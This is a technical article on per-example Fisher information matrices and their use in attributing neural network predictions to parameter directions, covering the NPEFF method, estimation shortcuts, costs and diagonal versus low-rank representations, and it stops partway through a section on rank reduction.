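# Per-example Fisher information: attributing a model's predictions to directions in its parameters

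## What a per-example Fisher matrix measures

A per-example Fisher matrix estimates how much a trained neural network's prediction for one input would change if the network's parameters changed slightly. The matrix has one row and one column for each parameter. Its name comes from the Fisher information matrix, which statisticians have used since the 1920s to describe how sharply a probability model depends on its parameters. Machine learning researchers usually average the Fisher matrix over many inputs. The per-example version keeps a separate matrix for each one. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs, use collections of these matrices to look for parts of a model that several predictions share.

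A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, written together as θ. Training sets their values, and a small network may have a million of them. A network that classifies inputs or picks the next word of a text produces a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs for one input. The probability of output y for input x is p(y | x, θ).

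Two more tools come from calculus and information theory. The gradient of a quantity is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the quantity rises when that parameter goes up a little. And the KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The sum runs over the possible outputs and is zero when the two distributions are equal. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is about 0.02 for a move from 50/50 to 60/40 and about 1.61 for a move from 50/50 to 99/1.

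### The definition

Take one input x and one possible output y. Let g(y) be the gradient of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to the parameters. Multiplying this vector by its own transpose gives the outer product g(y)g(y)ᵀ, a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th slope times the j-th. The per-example Fisher matrix is the average of these outer products, with each output weighted by the probability the model gives it:

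F(x) = E[ g(y) g(y)ᵀ ] = Σ p(y | x, θ) g(y) g(y)ᵀ

*NPEFF* (Matena and Raffel, 2023) starts from this definition and splits a collection of such matrices into shared parts. Writing out the full matrix is impractical for a real network, since a million parameters would mean a trillion entries. But F(x) always equals G(x)ᵀG(x), where G(x) is a much smaller factor with one row per possible output.

The expectation is taken over outputs drawn from the model's own distribution, so computing the matrix requires no labelled data. Many programs instead use only the gradient for the correct label and call the result an "empirical Fisher" matrix. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, argues that this substitute differs from the true Fisher matrix in subtle but important ways. For a single input, the difference can be large. If a two-class logistic model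 gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99, the label-only matrix is 99 times as large as the true one.

### Why it approximates the KL divergence

Adding a small vector δ to the parameters θ changes the predictive distribution for x from p(y | x, θ) to p(y | x, θ + δ). The KL divergence between the two distributions is a function of δ. In its Taylor expansion around δ = 0, the constant and linear terms are zero, which leaves a quadratic term plus smaller higher-order terms.

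The constant is the KL divergence at δ = 0, where nothing has changed, so it is zero.

The linear term is zero because its slope, −E[ g(y) ], is zero. Since g(y) = ∇p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, θ), weighting it by p and summing over the outputs gives the gradient of Σ p(y | x, θ). That sum is 1 for all θ, so its gradient is zero. The same result follows more quickly from the fact that the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero at δ = 0, which makes δ = 0 a minimum, where a smooth function has zero slope.

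What remains is the quadratic term, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence at δ = 0. The derivations in *FAdam* (2024) and *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) both go on to show that H is the Fisher matrix. The step takes one line. H equals minus the expected second derivative of log p, and the second derivative of log p is the second derivative of p divided by p, minus g(y)g(y)ᵀ. On averaging, the first part disappears for the same reason as before (the probabilities always sum to 1) and the second part gives F(x). Hence

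KL( p(y | x, θ) ‖ p(y | x, θ + δ) ) ≈ ½ δᵀ F(x) δ

with an error of third order in δ. KL divergence in general depends on which of the two distributions comes first, but Martens points out that the second-order term is the same either way round, so for small changes the choice hardly matters.

By the definition of F(x), δᵀF(x)δ equals Σ p(y | x, θ) (g(y)·δ)², where g(y)·δ is the first-order change in the log-probability of output y. So δᵀF(x)δ is the average squared change in log-probability, and the KL divergence is about half of it. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when δ leaves the log-probability of every output with nonzero probability unchanged to first order. Because it is quadratic in δ, doubling δ quadruples the predicted divergence.

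### A model with two weights

The smallest useful case is logistic regression with two inputs and two weights. The model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the logistic function converts that score into p, the probability of answering "yes". If both weights are zero, the input (1, 1) gets a score of 0, so p is 0.5.

For the output "yes", the gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p)x, which here is (0.5, 0.5). For "no", it is −px, or (−0.5, −0.5). The minus signs cancel in the outer product, so both outputs give the same 2 × 2 matrix, with every entry equal to 0.25, and their average is that matrix too. In general, the logistic model gives F(x) = p(1 − p)xxᵀ.

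| Change to the weights | ½ δᵀF(x)δ | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.020 | 0.0199 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| (0.2, −0.2) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2.0 | 1.325 |

The changes in the first and third rows both alter each weight by 0.2 and have the same length, but only one of them moves the prediction. In the other, the increase in the first weight and the decrease in the second cancel in the score. The off-diagonal entries of the matrix distinguish these two changes, which a list of separate sensitivities for each weight could not do. This is why the natural unit here is a parameter direction, a vector with one entry per parameter that fixes the proportions in which the parameters change together. The approximation is local, and in the last row, where the step is ten times as large, it overshoots by half.

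The factor p(1 − p) deserves a look too. It is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the same input has a matrix about 25 times smaller once the model is confident. The pattern carries over to networks with many classes. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) writes the Fisher matrix of such a classifier as an average over inputs, and the term for a single input is

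F(x) = Jᵀ ( diag(p) − ppᵀ ) J

where J holds the slopes of the class scores with respect to the parameters and p is now the vector of class probabilities. J depends on how the parameters feed into the scores. The middle matrix depends only on the predictive distribution, and it shrinks towards zero as one class takes all the probability. So a small value of δᵀF(x)δ has more than one possible cause. Perhaps δ barely moves the scores. Or it moves all of them up by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities where they were. Or it does move them against each other, but the model is so sure of its answer that the probabilities hardly respond.

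### Parameters, input features and training examples

F(x) shows which changes to the parameters would alter the model's prediction on x. Other common forms of attribution are used to answer different questions about the same prediction.

Many interpretability methods use gradients to find the input features, such as pixels or words, that most affect an output. They hold the parameters fixed and vary the input, so their results can differ from those of a Fisher matrix. In the two-weight model with both weights at zero, the prediction is 50/50 for every input, so the input gradient is zero for both features. The Fisher matrix at the input (1, 1) is not zero, because even a small change to the weights can shift the prediction.

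Influence functions, a second family, trace a prediction back to training examples. They estimate how the parameters would have differed if an example had been removed from the training data or added to it. Matena and Raffel note, in the 2026 journal version of their paper, that the second-derivative matrix in some influence calculations coincides with the Fisher matrix for transformers, the standard design for language models. But F(x) depends only on the input and the current parameters, so it would be the same whether the two zero weights came from training on perfectly balanced data or from no training at all.

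F(x) also measures a hypothetical effect, namely how the prediction would change if certain parameters were changed. It does not establish whether the model relied on those parameters to make the prediction.

### One prediction against the average

Most uses of Fisher information in machine learning involve the dataset Fisher matrix, the average of F(x) over a set of inputs. By the same derivation, it approximates the average KL divergence over those inputs. This makes it the right measure of how much a parameter change would disturb the model overall, but averaging loses much of the information about single predictions.

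A second input to the two-weight model, (1, −1), has a matrix with rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). For this input, the change (0.2, −0.2) has a predicted divergence of 0.020 and the change (0.2, 0.2) has one of zero, the reverse of the first input. Averaging the two matrices cancels the off-diagonal entries and leaves 0.25 in each diagonal entry. The averaged matrix gives both changes a predicted divergence of 0.010, and it gives the same value to any other change of that length. You can't tell from the average that one prediction depends only on the sum of the weights and the other only on their difference.

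### Where the idea came from

Describing an example by its parameter gradient is older than modern deep learning. Jaakkola and Haussler (1998), in *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers*, used generative models, which assign a probability to the input itself. They mapped each example to the gradient of its log-probability, which they called the Fisher score. Their measure of similarity between two examples, the Fisher kernel, is the inner product of the examples' scores, weighted by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. The matrix is an average over the model's whole distribution, so only the score is specific to an example.

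One of Jaakkola and Haussler's experiments shows that such gradients can help tell examples apart even when the model's output cannot. The task was to recognise splice sites, the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene, among 9,350 fragments of worm DNA. They deliberately picked the worst generative model they could, one that gives each of the four DNA letters a probability of 1/4 at every position and so assigns the same probability to every fragment. A classifier built on this model's gradients still did consistently better than two more sensible generative models used alone. Similarly, the two-weight model at zero has identical outputs for (1, 1) and (1, −1) but quite different sensitivities.

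The Fisher matrix is also used to measure parameter importance in continual learning, where one network is trained on several tasks in turn. Networks tend to forget the first task while learning the second. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) addressed this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* with elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the new task's training objective. For each parameter, the penalty is λ/2 times its diagonal Fisher value on the old task, times the squared distance from its old value. Summed over all parameters, this is λ times ½ δᵀFδ with the off-diagonal entries of F dropped, so the method in effect penalises the predicted change in the network's old behaviour. A network trained this way learned a long series of scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task with only a modest rise in its error rate. Loke, Quadri and colleagues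 (2025), in a replication with the same title, again found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also ran two checks that bear on attribution. First, they measured the overlap between the Fisher matrices of two tasks to see whether the tasks depended on the same weights. When the tasks differed only in a small scrambled square of the image, the overlap was high throughout the network. When nearly the whole image was scrambled, the overlap fell in the early layers but stayed high near the output, where the tasks share the same digit labels. Second, they added noise to the weights of a game-playing network. Noise confined to directions that their Fisher estimate marked as harmless should have done no damage, but it did as much as noise that was scaled down where the Fisher values were high. They concluded that the method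 was overconfident about which parameters were unimportant.

In *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021) used the same importance score to choose which parameters to train. They averaged the diagonal Fisher values over a sample of data, trained the parameters with the largest averages, and froze the rest. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, training 0.5% of the 330 million parameters in the language model BERT-large matched the performance of training all of them. Their version of the KL approximation omits the factor ½, which doesn't affect how the parameters rank.

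All of this work on importance pooled the data. Martin and Elster (2019) used a Fisher matrix for a single input in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, to detect inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They reasoned that an input which fits the learned parameters badly should have a large matrix. They reduced each matrix to one number, such as its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), and flagged inputs with high values. On handwritten digits, the trace separated altered from unaltered images with a score of 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A single number is enough to flag an input, but it leaves out the directions in the matrix, so it can't show whether two predictions are sensitive to the same change in the parameters.

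Matena and Raffel's method, NPEFF, keeps the directions in each per-example Fisher matrix. It approximates each matrix in a collection as a non-negative sum of components that the examples share. They hypothesise, as they already did in the 2023 preprint, that a network uses the same subset of its parameters to handle a characteristic common to several inputs. If so, that subset should leave a recurring pattern in those inputs' matrices. In the 2026 version, they say that using per-example Fisher matrices to characterise a model's processing is novel. Given Martin and Elster's earlier work, the claim seems fair for the purpose, but not for the matrix itself.

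## Computing the matrix for one prediction

F(x) is an average over the model's possible outputs, so the researcher must first decide what counts as an output. For an image classifier, the outputs are a fixed list of classes. A language model gives probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and the researcher has to turn these into a distribution over answers.

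### Choosing the outputs

In the 2026 version of their paper, Matena and Raffel make this choice separately for each of four tasks. Their main model is the 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, a small open language model.

SST2 is a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The prompt is the sentence followed by "Sentiment:". Matena and Raffel take the probabilities of the first tokens of "Negative" and "Positive" and rescale them to add up to 1. They do the same for the ten subject labels of Yahoo Answers Topics. This ignores the rest of the vocabulary. If the model assigned only 2% of the probability to the two sentiment words and the other 98% to words like "mixed", the rescaled distribution wouldn't show it. A parameter change that moved the same fraction of each label's probability to "mixed" would have a predicted divergence of zero.

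CLINC150 sorts requests to a virtual assistant into 151 intents. Its labels are often several tokens long, and many share a first word, so the outputs here are whole suffixes. Matena and Raffel compute the probability of each complete label as a continuation of the prompt, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1 over all 151 labels. This distinguishes labels that share a first word but favours short ones, because each additional token multiplies the label's probability by a number below 1. For example, unless something marks the end of a label, the label "credit limit change" can never score above the label "credit limit".

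For TriviaQA, a set of open quiz questions, the outputs are all the tokens in the vocabulary. The matrix therefore covers the whole next-token distribution, but only for the first token of the answer. A parameter change that turned "George Orwell" into "George Eliot" might not show up in the matrix, because both names begin with "George".

The calculation also requires choosing which parameters to include. Matena and Raffel leave out the embeddings, which convert tokens into vectors, and the normalisation parameters, to concentrate on the processing in between. Embeddings behave differently from the other parameters. In *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, Sun (2025) found that many embedding parameters of the language model RoBERTa-base had a Fisher value of exactly zero because their words never appeared in the inputs.

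### Building G(x)

With r outputs and n parameters, the low-rank factor G(x) has r rows and n columns. The row for output y is

√p(y) · ∇log p(y)

Each row of G(x) is weighted by √p(y) because G(x)ᵀG(x) sums the outer product of each row with itself, which squares the weight and gives the p(y) in the definition. In the two-weight model, the input (1, 1) gives the rows (0.354, 0.354) and (−0.354, −0.354), so every entry of G(x)ᵀG(x) is 0.25, as before. For a model with 360 million parameters and two outputs, G(x) has 720 million entries, while F(x) would have about 130 quadrillion.

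Each row takes one backward pass, the procedure that computes the gradient of a single number with respect to all the parameters. The program differentiates √p(y) log p(y), but it must treat √p(y) as a constant. If it differentiates the square root too, the product rule multiplies the row by 1 + ½ log p(y), which shrinks the row by about a third when p(y) is 0.5 and to almost zero when p(y) is 0.135. The program can avoid this error by differentiating 2√p(y) instead, because 2∇√p(y) equals √p(y)·∇log p(y). Sun uses this equivalent form for a second estimator.

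### Three gradients that are easy to confuse

Programs described as computing Fisher information differ in which outputs they take gradients for. The true Fisher matrix uses all outputs, weighted by the model's probabilities, and a program can estimate it from outputs sampled from the model. The empirical Fisher matrix uses only the correct label. G-NPEFF, the variant of NPEFF in the 2026 version that takes less compute, uses only the model's most probable output.

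Suppose a model assigns probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to answers A, B and C, and B is correct. The table compares the KL divergences that the three matrices predict for two changes to the parameters.

| Matrix built from | Change raises A's score by 0.2 | Change raises B's score by 0.2 and lowers C's by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs, weighted by probability | 0.0048 | 0.0120 |
| The correct label, B | 0.0032 | 0.0200 |
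| The predicted output, A | 0.0072 | 0 |
| Exact KL divergence | 0.0049 | 0.0120 |

Only the true matrix comes close in both columns. The third row has a zero because moving probability between B and C doesn't change A's probability to first order.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) make the fullest case against the correct-label version in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. They point out that the name "empirical Fisher" wrongly suggests an estimate from samples, because the labels come from the data and not from the model's distribution. Some statisticians also use the name for what machine learning researchers call the Fisher matrix. Defenders of the substitute argue that the two matrices agree once the model fits the data, but Kunstner and colleagues accept this only for a model that can reproduce the true distribution of labels and has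 seen enough data for its size. Their logistic regressions classified 73% of examples correctly on data that satisfied the model's assumptions and at least 85% on data that broke them. The empirical matrix approximated the Fisher matrix poorly in the higher-accuracy cases, even at the best-fitting parameters.

Large neural networks can also fit their training data almost perfectly. The gradient for each correct label is then close to zero, and so is the empirical matrix. In the two-class logistic model, when the correct label has probability 0.99, the empirical matrix is 99 times smaller than the true Fisher matrix.

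Much of this argument concerns optimisation, where the matrix rescales training steps and its size matters. Size matters less for attribution, because NPEFF rescales every matrix to the same size before decomposing the collection, but rescaling can't restore the directions that a single gradient leaves out. Kunstner and colleagues note that the gradient for one output drawn from the model takes the same computation as the gradient for the label and gives the true matrix on average, so saving computation is not much of a reason to use the label. Even so, they report that outside programmers have re-implemented elastic weight consolidation with the empirical version.

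Using the predicted output is appealing because it needs no labels and involves no randomness, but it is biased. Kunstner and colleagues say that it can help by reducing variance but can also backfire. In their example, regression with squared error, the most likely output is the model's own prediction, so the gradient there is always zero, and so is the whole matrix. A classifier's matrix is not always zero, but as the table shows, it does not reflect shifts among the answers that the model ranks lower.

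### Why r outputs give at most r − 1 directions

The rows of G(x) are not independent of each other. Multiply each row by √p(y) and add them up:

Σ √p(y) · √p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = 0

The sum is zero for the same reason that the linear term of the KL divergence is zero. So any row with a nonzero probability is a linear combination of the others, and F(x) has rank at most r − 1. The rank is the number of independent parameter directions that change the prediction at first order.

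Sun reaches the same limit through the formula F(x) = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. The middle matrix maps any vector of equal entries to zero, because raising every class score by the same amount doesn't change the predicted probabilities. With r classes, that leaves r − 1 independent ways to change the distribution.

### With two outputs, the choice of gradient disappears

For two outputs the limit is 1, and the consequences go further than they might seem to. Call the probabilities p₁ and p₂ and the gradients g₁ and g₂. Since p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ = 0, the second gradient is g₂ = −(p₁/p₂)g₁. Putting this into the definition gives

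F(x) = p₁g₁g₁ᵀ + p₂(p₁/p₂)²g₁g₁ᵀ = (p₁/p₂) g₁g₁ᵀ

The true matrix is therefore a multiple of the matrix built from g₁ alone, so the two are identical once scaled to the same size. This holds whether output 1 is the predicted output, the correct label or a random draw.

NPEFF and G-NPEFF both rescale their matrices in this way, so they decompose the same data on SST2. Their results are consistent with this. Matena and Raffel count the components whose 16 top examples all have the same correct label but not the same prediction. On SST2, the share was 15.0% for NPEFF and 14.6% for G-NPEFF with SmolLM2-360M, and 16.0% for both with GPT2 Medium. Across five random seeds on SmolLM2-360M, NPEFF's share ranged from 14.6% to 16.0%, so the difference between the methods is no larger than the variation between runs of one method.

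Matena and Raffel explain the similarity by saying that with few classes, the gradient captures a significant part of the model's behaviour. For exactly two classes, the algebra shows that the gradient contains everything the rescaled matrix does, so the agreement on SST2 is no evidence that G-NPEFF is a good approximation to NPEFF. Only tasks with three or more outputs can test the approximation, and on Yahoo Answers, which has ten topics, the two methods produce very different components.

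### Large vocabularies

With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, computing G(x) exactly would take one backward pass per vocabulary token for each input. Matena and Raffel compare two ways to avoid this.

The simpler way is to draw k outputs from the model's distribution, take the gradient of the log-probability of each, and divide by √k to get k rows. The matrix built from these rows equals F(x) on average. Soen and Sun (2021), in *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning*, estimated Fisher matrices for a single input this way and found that, for a randomly initialised network, the error fell as they drew more outputs. But the sample often misses unlikely outputs. With eight draws, an output with probability 0.05 is missing about two times in three. Kunstner and colleagues add that extra draws waste computation, because each backward pass repeats most of the work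 of the one before.

Matena and Raffel prefer a random projection over the outputs, which mixes all of them into a few rows:

1. Run the model on x and list the r numbers √p(y) log p(y), treating the square roots as constants.
2. Multiply the list by a random matrix A that has r columns but only a few rows, such as 8 or 16.
3. Take the gradient of each of the resulting numbers.

Differentiation is linear, so the resulting rows form AG(x), and multiplying this matrix by its own transpose gives G(x)ᵀAᵀAG(x). If AᵀA were the identity matrix, this would be exactly F(x). Matena and Raffel write AᵀA ≈ I in their proof, which is best read as a statement about the average over draws of A. When A has 8 rows and 151 columns, AᵀA has rank at most 8, so it can't be close to the 151 × 151 identity matrix in any single draw. Suppose A is a single row of random plus and minus signs. The product then contains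 the correct outer product for every output, because each sign multiplied by itself is positive. It also contains cross terms between different outputs, but these are as likely to be negative as positive, so they average to zero.

Sun studied this one-row version under the name "Hutchinson's estimate" and proved that the standard deviation of each estimated diagonal entry is at most √2 times the entry's true value. Averaging independent rows lowers this limit to about half the true value with 8 rows and about a third with 16.

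Sampling has no such guarantee. In the two-class logistic model with a probability of 0.99, a single draw usually gives a matrix 99 times too small, but one time in a hundred it gives one 99 times too large. A single row of random signs gives a matrix about 20% too large or too small. With two outputs, rescaling corrects both errors, but with many outputs a poor estimate also gets the directions wrong.

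Sun also measured the error on real networks, for the diagonal of a Fisher matrix summed over 8,192 inputs. On MNLI, a three-class task about whether one sentence follows from another, the average relative error was 0.16 with random signs and 53.9 with the correct labels. On SST2 the errors were 0.18 and 1.15. Both methods ran at about the same speed. The error with random signs would be somewhat higher for a single input's matrix, since summing over many batches with fresh signs cancels much of the noise. Sun left sampling out of the comparison because it needs a separate backward pass for each input.

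The direct evidence comparing sampling with projection comes from Matena and Raffel's own experiment, which used as many samples as projections (8 on CLINC150 and 16 on TriviaQA). On CLINC150, 20.5% of components had a common correct label but no common prediction with projections, compared with 11.3% with sampling. This gap is much wider than the variation across five random starts of the decomposition with projections, which gave 18.9% to 21.3%. They suggest that sampling misses the correct label when the model gives it a low probability, which fits how sampling works. On TriviaQA, the share of components whose top examples all had the same prediction was 27.4% with projections and 18.7% with sampling. Most of their other measures were similar for both methods.

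It is less clear how many projections are enough. Matena and Raffel ran decompositions of TriviaQA with different numbers of projections and scored how similar each was to a decomposition with 64, where 1 would mean identical components. A single projection scored 0.51, four scored 0.67 and sixteen scored 0.79. They call even the single-projection result "fairly similar", which seems generous given that two decompositions with 64 projections and different random seeds scored 0.88. Their main TriviaQA experiment used sixteen, which probably still misses some information.

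Sun also tested saving backward passes by keeping only the strongest directions of the middle matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, instead of mixing the outputs at random. This may suit a model with confident predictions. On MNLI, with a model already trained for the task, keeping one direction cut the error from 0.16 to 0.11. On a task with 100 image classes and an untrained final layer, it raised the error from 0.11 to 0.97, because the probabilities were spread over so many classes that no single direction stood out.

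### What it costs

Matena and Raffel report approximate times for SmolLM2-360M on one A6000, a workstation graphics card. The total time for each task is their time per example multiplied by the number of examples.

| Task | Seconds per F(x) | Seconds per predicted-output gradient | Examples | Time for every F(x) | Time for the decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 60,000 | 8 hours | 15 minutes |
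| Yahoo Answers Topics | 3.5 | 0.40 | 100,000 | 97 hours | 3.3 hours |
| CLINC150 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 23,700 | 53 hours | 11 minutes |
| TriviaQA | 2.3 | 0.69 | 133,838 | 86 hours | 2.4 hours |

Computing the matrices takes far longer than decomposing them (about 53 hours versus 649 seconds on CLINC150), so the obvious way to save time is to run fewer backward passes. For the ten topics of Yahoo Answers, computing F(x) takes about nine times as long as computing a single gradient, roughly as expected from ten rows. On SST2 the second row is unnecessary, since one gradient and the factor p₁/p₂ give the exact matrix.

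CLINC150 takes the longest per example even though it uses only eight projections. This is probably because the rescaled probability of any one label depends on the probabilities of all 151, and the model has to process each label as a separate continuation. Even the gradient for a single label takes about four times as long as on SST2.

Other methods start from a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output, which can be collected without a backward pass. Collecting them for all of CLINC150 takes about 80 seconds. The slowest activation method in Matena and Raffel's comparison, a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a few active features), then needs nearly two hours of training. Matena and Raffel say that computing the matrices is the bottleneck in applying NPEFF to large models. Each example's matrix is independent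 of the others, so the work is easy to split up. For a model with 360 million parameters, spreading the work evenly over 64 such cards would reduce the 53 hours to about 50 minutes.

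## Choosing between a diagonal and a low-rank representation

With the 151 intents of CLINC150 and a model of 360 million parameters, the exact factor G(x) has around 50 billion entries, and NPEFF needs a factor for each of 23,700 requests. To save space, a researcher who has computed the gradients for an input can store only the diagonal of F(x) or a compressed version of G(x).

### One number per parameter

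The diagonal representation has one non-negative number for each parameter. Entry i is the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to parameter i, which equals the sum of the squares in column i of G(x). G(x) can't be recovered from the diagonal. Computing the diagonal exactly takes the same backward passes as computing G(x), so the diagonal saves only storage.

For a parameter change δ, the diagonal predicts a KL divergence of

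½ Σ Fᵢᵢ δᵢ²

The diagonal estimate agrees with the full matrix when only one parameter changes. When several change, it adds up their separate effects and ignores how parameters can reinforce or cancel each other. In the two-weight model with both weights at zero, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have the diagonal (0.25, 0.25).

| Change to the weights | Full matrix, input (1, 1) | Full matrix, input (1, −1) | Diagonal, either input |
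|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.020 | 0 | 0.010 |
| (0.2, −0.2) | 0 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

For the input (1, 1), the last change has no effect, but the diagonal predicts a divergence of 0.01. It also predicts 0.01 for the change (0.2, 0.2), which is half the correct value.

The diagonal's value of 0.01 is the average of the two right answers. More generally, if each parameter moves by a fixed amount, up or down at random, the interactions cancel on average, and the diagonal and the full matrix predict exactly the same average effect. The diagonal therefore estimates the effect of unstructured noise reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to directions in which many parameters act together, which NPEFF is designed to find. For these directions, the diagonal can predict a sizeable effect when the true effect is zero. It can also underestimate the effect by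 a factor of n, the number of parameters, if all n are equally sensitive and push the model's prediction the same way.

How much the diagonal loses also depends on how the model is parameterized. Suppose the two-weight model stored s = w₁ + w₂ and d = w₁ − w₂ instead of the weights. The score for (1, 1) would be s and the score for (1, −1) would be d. The model would compute the same function, but the matrix for each of these inputs would have a single nonzero entry, on the diagonal, so the diagonal would be exact. For a real network, nobody knows in advance which coordinates would make the diagonal exact.

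### Noise in an estimated diagonal

With many outputs, even the diagonal usually has to be estimated from sampled outputs. *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (Soen and Sun, 2024) compares two ways to estimate it. One squares the first derivative of each sampled output's log-probability, and the other takes the negative of the second derivative. Both give the true diagonal on average, but the second does so only if the network's activation functions are smooth, which excludes ReLU, a common activation function with a kink at zero.

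The variance of both estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples. For the squared slope, the variance also grows with the fourth power of the slopes of the class scores, while for the second derivative it depends on how curved the scores are as functions of the parameters. In the last layer of a typical network, the scores are linear in the weights, so their curvature is zero and the second-derivative estimate is exact with a single sample. The two-weight model is a single layer of this kind, so its second-derivative estimate is p(1 − p)xᵢ² whichever output is sampled.

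Second derivatives take a lot of computation in the earlier layers, and the resulting estimate can be negative, unlike a squared first derivative. A negative sensitivity makes no sense and would be a problem for any decomposition that requires non-negative data.

Soen and Sun also split the variance of an estimated dataset Fisher matrix into a part due to the choice of inputs and a part due to the sampled outputs. Both parts shrink as the number of inputs grows, so one sampled output per input may be enough for an average over 10,000 inputs. A per-example matrix uses only one input, so the only way to reduce its sampling noise is to sample more outputs for that input, or to sum over all outputs instead of sampling them.

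### Comparing predictions through the factor

The low-rank factor keeps every interaction, and it is exact until someone truncates it. It also allows comparisons between matrices that are themselves far too large to write out. The size of F(x) is usually its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity of two such matrices is their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Both follow from the factors:

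‖F(x)‖ = ‖G(x)G(x)ᵀ‖

⟨F(x), F(x′)⟩ = ‖G(x)G(x′)ᵀ‖²

The matrices on the right are only r × r, where r is the number of outputs, so each has four entries for a two-class task. NPEFF uses the norm to rescale its matrices and the inner products to fit its components.

In the two-weight model, the rows of G(x) are ±(0.354, 0.354) for the input (1, 1) and ±(0.354, −0.354) for (1, −1). The two directions are orthogonal, so every entry of G(x)G(x′)ᵀ is zero, and the two Fisher matrices have zero similarity. Comparing only their diagonals would group the two inputs together, because the diagonals are identical.

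### A comparison from 2023

In their 2023 preprint, Matena and Raffel ran NPEFF with both representations on two models. One was BERT on language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the other was ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. They changed the parameters along each component they found and measured the KL ratio, which is the average effect on the component's top examples divided by the average effect on random examples. A higher ratio means the change was more selective.

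| Model and task | Classes | Median KL ratio, low-rank | Median KL ratio, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, language inference | 3 | 7.64 | 5.26 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,000 | 2.45 | 4.81 |

The low-rank version did better on the language task and clearly worse on the vision task. Matena and Raffel attribute the vision result to storage. At the time, they compressed each factor by keeping only its largest entries, and a high-rank matrix is hard to approximate that way. This explanation is plausible because ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so an exact factor with 1,000 rows would have 25 billion entries.

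They also cautioned that the two versions used different methods to turn a component into a parameter change. Some difference is hard to avoid because a diagonal component gives a size for each parameter but no sign, so the method needs another way to choose whether to increase or decrease each one. The ratios therefore reflect the perturbation method as well as the representation. The two tasks also differ in model, type of data and number of classes, so we can't tell which difference reversed the ranking.

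These results are now mainly of historical interest. The 2026 version drops the diagonal variant, replaces the old compression with random projection, and tests only language models. If Matena and Raffel were right about the cause, the ImageNet result is evidence against the old compression, not against low-rank factors. Rerunning the vision experiment with random projection would have shown whether they were right, but they did not do this.

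### Keeping the largest entries

For BERT with three classes, G(x) has about 330 million entries. The 2023 method kept the 65,536 largest, about one in 5,000, and set the rest to zero. Matena and Raffel scored how close the truncated matrices were to the originals, and the scores peaked near 0.15. Keeping four times as many entries, 262,144, raised the scores only to between 0.2 and 0.25. Most of the matrix was evidently spread over very many small entries.

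Truncating a low-rank factor can bring back the diagonal's problem. In the two-weight model, each row has two entries of equal size. If a program keeps only the first, the rows for both (1, 1) and (1, −1) become ±(0.354, 0), and the two inputs look the same again. The low-rank version still had the higher KL ratio on language inference, so a heavily truncated factor can be useful.

### Reducing the number of rows

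The singular value decomposition (SVD) offers a less destructive way to shrink G(x). It rewrites the factor as

G = UΣVᵀ

where the rows of Vᵀ are orthogonal parameter directions and Σ holds their strengths in decreasing order. The matrix U disappears from GᵀG, since UᵀU is the identity. A program can therefore store ΣVᵀ and drop the weakest rows. In the two-weight model, the two rows for (1, 1) collapse into the single row (0.5, 0.5) with no loss at all. In general r outputs need at most r − 1 rows, and removing any more costs accuracy unless the extra directions are very weak.

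The accuracy of a one-direction approximation depends largely on how confident the prediction is. Sun analyses the middle matrix of the classifier formula, diag(p) − ppᵀ, and shows that the approximation's error is at most the length of the probability vector after its largest and smallest entries are removed. With probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, this limit is 0.05, while the norm of the whole matrix is 0.14. With 100 equally likely classes, the limit is 0.099 and the norm is 0.0995, so one direction captures almost nothing. This fits the contrast in his experiments between MNLI and the untrained 100-class layer.

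Sun also examines the shortcut of keeping diag(p) and dropping ppᵀ. For C classes, the error is at least 1/C and grows as the model becomes more confident. At probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the true middle matrix has a norm of about 0.02, but the error is 0.98, so the shortcut would make a nearly certain prediction look very sensitive. These figures don't apply to the parameter diagonal, because diag(p) is a diagonal over class scores, but both approximations discard the terms that cancel.

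Matena and Raffel tested rank reduction on TriviaQA, using 40,000 questions and 256 components. They shortened factors that originally had 64 rows, then scored the resulting decompositions against the decomposition of the full factors, as in their test of the number of projections.

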